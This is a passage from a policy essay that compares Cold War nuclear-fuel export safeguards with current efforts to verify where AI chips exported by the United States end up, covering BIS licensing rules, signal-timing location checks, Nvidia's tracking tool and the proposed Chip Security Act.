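Most customers who went elsewhere for enrichment after 1974 remained under inspection, which suggests that inspection did not depend on the American monopoly. Euratom still inspected the Europeans who bought Soviet enrichment, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection whoever sold them the fuel. The 1981 GAO report counted 12 new ratifications of the treaty since the 1978 Act, including those of Egypt, Turkey and Indonesia, but could not determine how much American policy had contributed.

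The monopoly was still important in creating the rule, because the United States obtained its inspection rights and moved many of them to the IAEA while its customers had few alternatives. If Eurodif and Urenco had been selling fuel in 1964, Israel and Turkey could have responded to the AEC's short renewals by changing suppliers. By the time the monopoly ended, the IAEA had inspectors and accepted procedures, and the new sellers had more to gain from a common rule than from undercutting it.

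In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group went further and made IAEA safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material a general condition of new supply to states without nuclear weapons. Kissinger had been right that other suppliers would not follow immediately, but they could be persuaded, as GAO had said. It took 16 years, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program after the 1991 Gulf War did much to persuade them.

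The United States lost the power to demand more than the common minimum from a buyer with other options, but it could still get more from a buyer that wanted something else from it. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates, which wanted American technology and political support, promised in its agreement for cooperation not to enrich or reprocess, although the United States by then supplied only a modest share of the world's enrichment. Paducah, the last of the three diffusion plants, closed in 2013, and American utilities kept buying much of their enriched uranium from Russia until Congress passed a ban in 2024, with waivers possible through 2027.

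The spread of enrichment technology weakened American control more than the loss of sales did. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on Urenco's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it and use about a twentieth of the electricity that diffusion does. He took home designs and lists of parts suppliers, and Pakistan used them to make highly enriched uranium for bombs. Pakistan did not need to buy enriched uranium for this, so neither American fuel conditions nor the suppliers' common rules on fuel gave anyone leverage over it.

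## What carries over to verifying AI chips

AI chips are processors built to train and run large AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of those sold abroad. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

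The US government therefore wants to know, as the AEC did with nuclear exports, whether foreign buyers of AI chips are keeping to the conditions of export. It has weaker rights to find out than the AEC had in the Netherlands in 1956.

### What an export license requires

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. They also need one to send these chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that later takes on such customers needs a license at that point,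 and one that already serves them has until mid-February 2027 to get one.

This resembles the AEC's principle of pursuit, since American conditions follow the chip after the sale. Enforcement differs, because the rule relies mainly on sellers and data centers to investigate who their customers are and who owns them.

BIS came closer to requiring verification in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the rule made one kind of bulk authorization for data center operators depend on the applicant's ability to show that chips had not left the intended country. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule.

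In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The United States does not appear to have published any chip agreement with another government that gives American officials access to "all places and data", as the Dutch agreement did.

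### Officers and site visits

BIS can send officials on end-use checks to see whether a buyer exists, has the goods and uses them as the license application described. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, who covered everything the bureau controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If each check took four working weeks, as an AEC inspection roughly did, a dozen officers working on nothing else could do about 140 a year. Most end-use checks are much shorter, but the officers also have far more buyers to visit than the AEC had reactors.

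The closest thing to a bilateral inspection agreement with China is a 2004 exchange of letters, under which the Chinese commerce ministry arranges end-use visits and accompanies the American officials. The ministry could delay a visit almost indefinitely, so in October 2022 BIS set a timetable for responding to delays, something the AEC did not have. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on a list of buyers it cannot verify, and after another 60 days it can move the company to a much stricter list.

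Besides visits, BIS gets leads from trade data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures. American indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten chip smuggling schemes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and transshipment. This is the AEC's method of comparing two countries' records, and it works for outsiders as well as officials.

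*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes on-site inspection as effective but too labor-intensive for routine use and recommends it for high-risk exports. Video walkthroughs cost less, but a dishonest buyer could stage one or generate it with AI.

### Location verification by signal delay

A chip can also help show its location. Shao (2026) sorts the technical methods into those that have the device report its own position, infer it from the surrounding network or time a signal. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because the signals do not penetrate data centers and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

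In the timing method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so

greatest possible distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a Malaysian company declares that its chips are in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and a server in Singapore times a chip's reply. If the signal travels over fiber and the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fiber. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fiber, so a cautious checker would allow for that speed too.

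| Reply takes | Greatest distance by fiber | Greatest distance by radio | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 milliseconds | 30 km | 45 km | Singapore or just across the border |
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | Southern Malaysia or nearby Indonesia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Much of Southeast Asia, but not mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Southern China as well |

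A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Johor by altering the delay. To fake the location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the server, which would be difficult. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports, however, that an adversary with enough resources could fake a chip's location.

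Voltgrid also reports CSET's judgment that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, which corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. The method therefore cannot reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor, but it can distinguish either from China, which matters more to export control. The less harmful error is a false alarm, in which a slow network makes an honest buyer's chips appear to have moved.

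IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, it could be cheap because the chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. These estimates cover the technology better than the investigations that would follow when chips fail to respond. If one chip in a hundred failed to respond for innocent reasons, a fleet of a million would produce 10,000 cases to investigate.

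CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most careful assessment so far. It favors a centralized timing system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. That result depends on assumptions about how often smugglers would defeat the checks, which nobody has tested at scale. CSET itself warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention.

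### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use it. Nvidia also promised to continue its own visits to customers after shipment.

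The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, under a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid points out that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered models and no penalty for operators that refuse. Signed self-reporting works only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so older chips would need another check.

### The Chip Security Act

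Congress is considering a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In early December the bill was not yet law, and negotiators were discussing whether to include it in the annual defense bill, along with two other chip-security measures.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal training, quotes the committee's text of the bill at length. Under that text, within a year of enactment, rather than the 180 days in the original bill, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. It could also require stronger mechanisms, but it would not have to,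 and they could take about four years to become mandatory. Keeping a register of every exported chip's location and user would also be optional.

Like Section 123 in 1954, the bill leaves the content of the safeguards to an agency. It is stricter in that it requires a means of checking, which Section 123 did not.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account. The method described above gives little reason to doubt Foster,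 although a feasible method can still be easy to evade.

### Counting chips

Chips are much easier to account for than uranium. They have serial numbers, do not stick in pipes, and do not change into something else during use. The material balance for a data center should therefore come out at exactly zero, as it did for the few fuel elements in an early research reactor. At a plant handling uranium powder, a government could hide a steady theft within ordinary measurement errors, but a chip smuggler could not do the same because counting chips involves no such errors.

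Inspectors therefore need to check only a small sample. If a data center has declared 10,000 chips and 5 percent are missing, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance. For a given missing share, the required sample hardly grows with the size of the data center.

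These figures hold only if the inspector can recognize a genuine chip. A smuggler could leave a dummy server in the rack, much as a reactor operator could have put a dummy element in the fuel pond. Chips that sign messages with a secret key protect against this better than serial numbers on labels, because a dummy doesn't have the key.

Records for chips are weaker than the AEC's records for fuel. The AEC shipped fuel under an agreement with a government, which was then responsible for it. Chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can smuggle the chips. In the wider chip trade, chips were already being diverted before the AI controls began. CNAS (2023), a post from the Center for a New American Security, reports that about $570 million worth of American chips went to Russia from Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022, despite sanctions.

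CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be and to keep checking, even after the chip changes hands several times. IAPS also suggests a central chip registry. The nuclear record strongly supports both proposals. If Congress leaves the registry optional, the government could easily lose track of chips, as it did with the highly enriched uranium it exported.

Small nuclear thefts are tolerable because a government can't build a bomb with 1 kilogram of plutonium. Chips have no such threshold, since even one smuggled server is a useful computer. But a few hundred missing chips matter little to national security, so regulators can concentrate on large operations. Tavenner's interviewee describes the aim as disrupting large smuggling rings, which is close to the modest goal that five nuclear suppliers agreed on in London in 1959.

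### Notice, and instruments in the buyer's hands

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits would let a dishonest buyer move incriminating chips before the auditors arrive, and cites nuclear inspections as the model for surprise visits. But the AEC usually gave about three weeks' notice of its inspections. Such notice is a more serious weakness with chips, because used fuel is intensely radioactive and takes heavy equipment to move, while someone could truck borrowed servers into a data center over a weekend and remove them after the visit.

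Timing checks remove most of this problem, because the server can contact a chip at any hour without an embassy's help. Their results are also harder to fake than readings from the AEC's power meters, because they depend on the speed of light and a key inside the chip.

The operator controls the connection, though, and can unplug it. An offline chip might be broken, in storage, behind a strict firewall or diverted to Shenzhen. The Chip Security Act requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of prohibited countries. This rule works only if someone follows up on the offline chips, which again requires human inspectors.

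### Use from another country

The greatest difference from uranium is that a buyer can use a chip remotely. A Chinese company can rent time on a computer in Johor and train a model there over the internet. Checks that the chips are still in place would not detect this, because every chip would respond to the server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, every serial number would match, and an inspector would find all the racks full.

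The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for buyers excluded by export controls. A reactor could be misused in a similar way, to make plutonium from undeclared uranium. But doing so left material behind, and the IAEA eventually found traces of one such experiment in samples from Seoul, years after it took place. Rented computing leaves mostly billing records and logs, which the operator keeps.

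This is a reason to check customers rather than rely on location checks alone, and the November rule moves in that direction. Remote use makes enforcement easier in one respect, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas taking plutonium back required the buyer's cooperation. The difficulty is getting the company to do so when the customer pays well and may have a shell company in a third country.

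### Leverage without refuelling

Unlike a light-water reactor, a chip needs no regular refuelling, only electricity and cooling. Once a buyer has it, Nvidia could withhold repairs and software updates, but the chip would probably keep working for years.

The threat therefore concerns the next purchase, and so far it has been strong. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies must join a monitoring program to become official partners. The AEC used its short renewals in much the same way.

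That worked while buyers had no other supplier. Transformer reports that the industry fears tracking will drive customers away from American chips, a version of the old worry about losing sales to suppliers with looser terms. Rival sellers of enrichment came to adopt the American rule on inspection, but most of them were allies. China, the main alternative source of AI chips, would have no interest in a common rule designed to keep chips from Chinese companies.

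Highly enriched uranium stays dangerous for longer than any agreement lasts, so the AEC's rights over it could expire too soon. Chip agreements need not solve this problem, because a 20-year-old chip is obsolete and conditions that hold for five or six years would cover most of a chip's useful life.

Agreements to verify AI chips need to solve the problem of powers going unused. The American right to check Euratom had largely fallen out of use within about twelve years, and BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

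### Who does the checking

In the 1950s nobody proposed that General Electric should inspect the reactors it sold. The AEC was not neutral either, since it promoted nuclear power and wanted the sales, but its inspectors' salaries did not depend on them. Nvidia, if it verified its own chips, would be checking the customers who provide its income. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of putting his company's profits ahead of national security for years (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that the company had complied with the controls.

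The conflict of interest matters most when companies decide what to report. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, reassures critics of government surveillance that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy, but the government would hear about violations without being able to judge how hard anyone had looked for them. The United States was in the same position after it handed inspections to the IAEA. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

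BIS exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent from the new license for the five high-risk countries if the exporter reports the transaction (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The exemption is reasonable, because American courts can reach these companies. It also repeats the bargain with Euratom, in which trust and reporting replaced visits. But Euratom had its own inspectors and could take an operator to court, whereas the report to BIS comes from the company that made the sale.

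### What the precedent supports

The arguments for supplier-run checks are mostly practical. rebuilding.tech argues that if exports to allied and neutral countries depend on security features, chip companies will compete to build better ones, at no extra cost to the government. IAPS urges chip designers to start experimenting themselves, and AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure check would give BIS an early signal of suspicious activity. The nuclear agreements support the advice to start early, as the AEC did when it secured broad rights in 1956. They support supplier-run checks much less, because the rights belonged to the American government and its inspectors had their own shipping records.

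Others see lessons for international verification. Mauricio Baker argued in the 2023 report *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the challenges of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control has managed. That preparation would include building an initial, incomplete system that governments could extend later. Rehman wants a compulsory chip register partly because it would help to verify a future treaty. An international body could also count chips from every supplier, as the IAEA could count plutonium from American and British reactors together. A Malaysian company might accept that body's inspectors more readily than inspectors from Nvidia or the US government.

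Countries accepted IAEA inspection because it came with reactors and fuel. American chip policy is meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, so China would have little reason to join, or even tolerate, an agency that enforced it. An international inspectorate makes sense for an agreement that limits the large AI developers on all sides, including the American ones. Until such an agreement exists, the best available parallel is a group of suppliers with common rules.

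Critics of chip tracking give reasons to think the comparison is misleading. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the Chip Security Act was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines whether technical controls inside chips can replace institutions that enforce the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's point about cloud access is more fundamental, because safeguards were designed to track a material, while the aim here is to control computation. If most Chinese companies can rent access to chips they cannot import, even perfect accounts of the chips would show very little.

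That objection seems right about location checks alone. It is less persuasive against the other lessons from nuclear safeguards, since keeping independent records, paying enough inspectors and using existing rights would matter just as much in checking a cloud company's customers.

### A test

The AEC never published a blind trial of its inspectors, but BIS could run one on a chip verification system fairly cheaply. With the cooperation of a few data centers, officials would secretly move some chips to another country, unplug others, and try to copy a key from one chip to a device elsewhere. They would then measure how many of these cases the system reported, how quickly it reported them, and how many chips it flagged by mistake. If the system detected all of 30 secret moves, BIS could be about 95 percent confident that the system would miss fewer than one in ten moves of that kind.

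To settle who should run the checks, the trial would need to have Nvidia, a third party and BIS work separately from the same signals, and then compare how many cases each refers for investigation. If Nvidia referred nearly as many as the others, its conflict of interest would be mostly theoretical, and the government could avoid paying for a new organization.

Some of the evidence already exists. Investigators can use the serial numbers on seized smuggled chips to look up where the vendor's records and any earlier site visit had placed them. If the records showed most of the chips still at an approved data center, current vendor checks are failing. License applications under the November rule will also give BIS its first broad view of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. If that is several times what 450,000 smuggled chips could provide, audits of cloud customers deserve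 much more of the budget than location verification.
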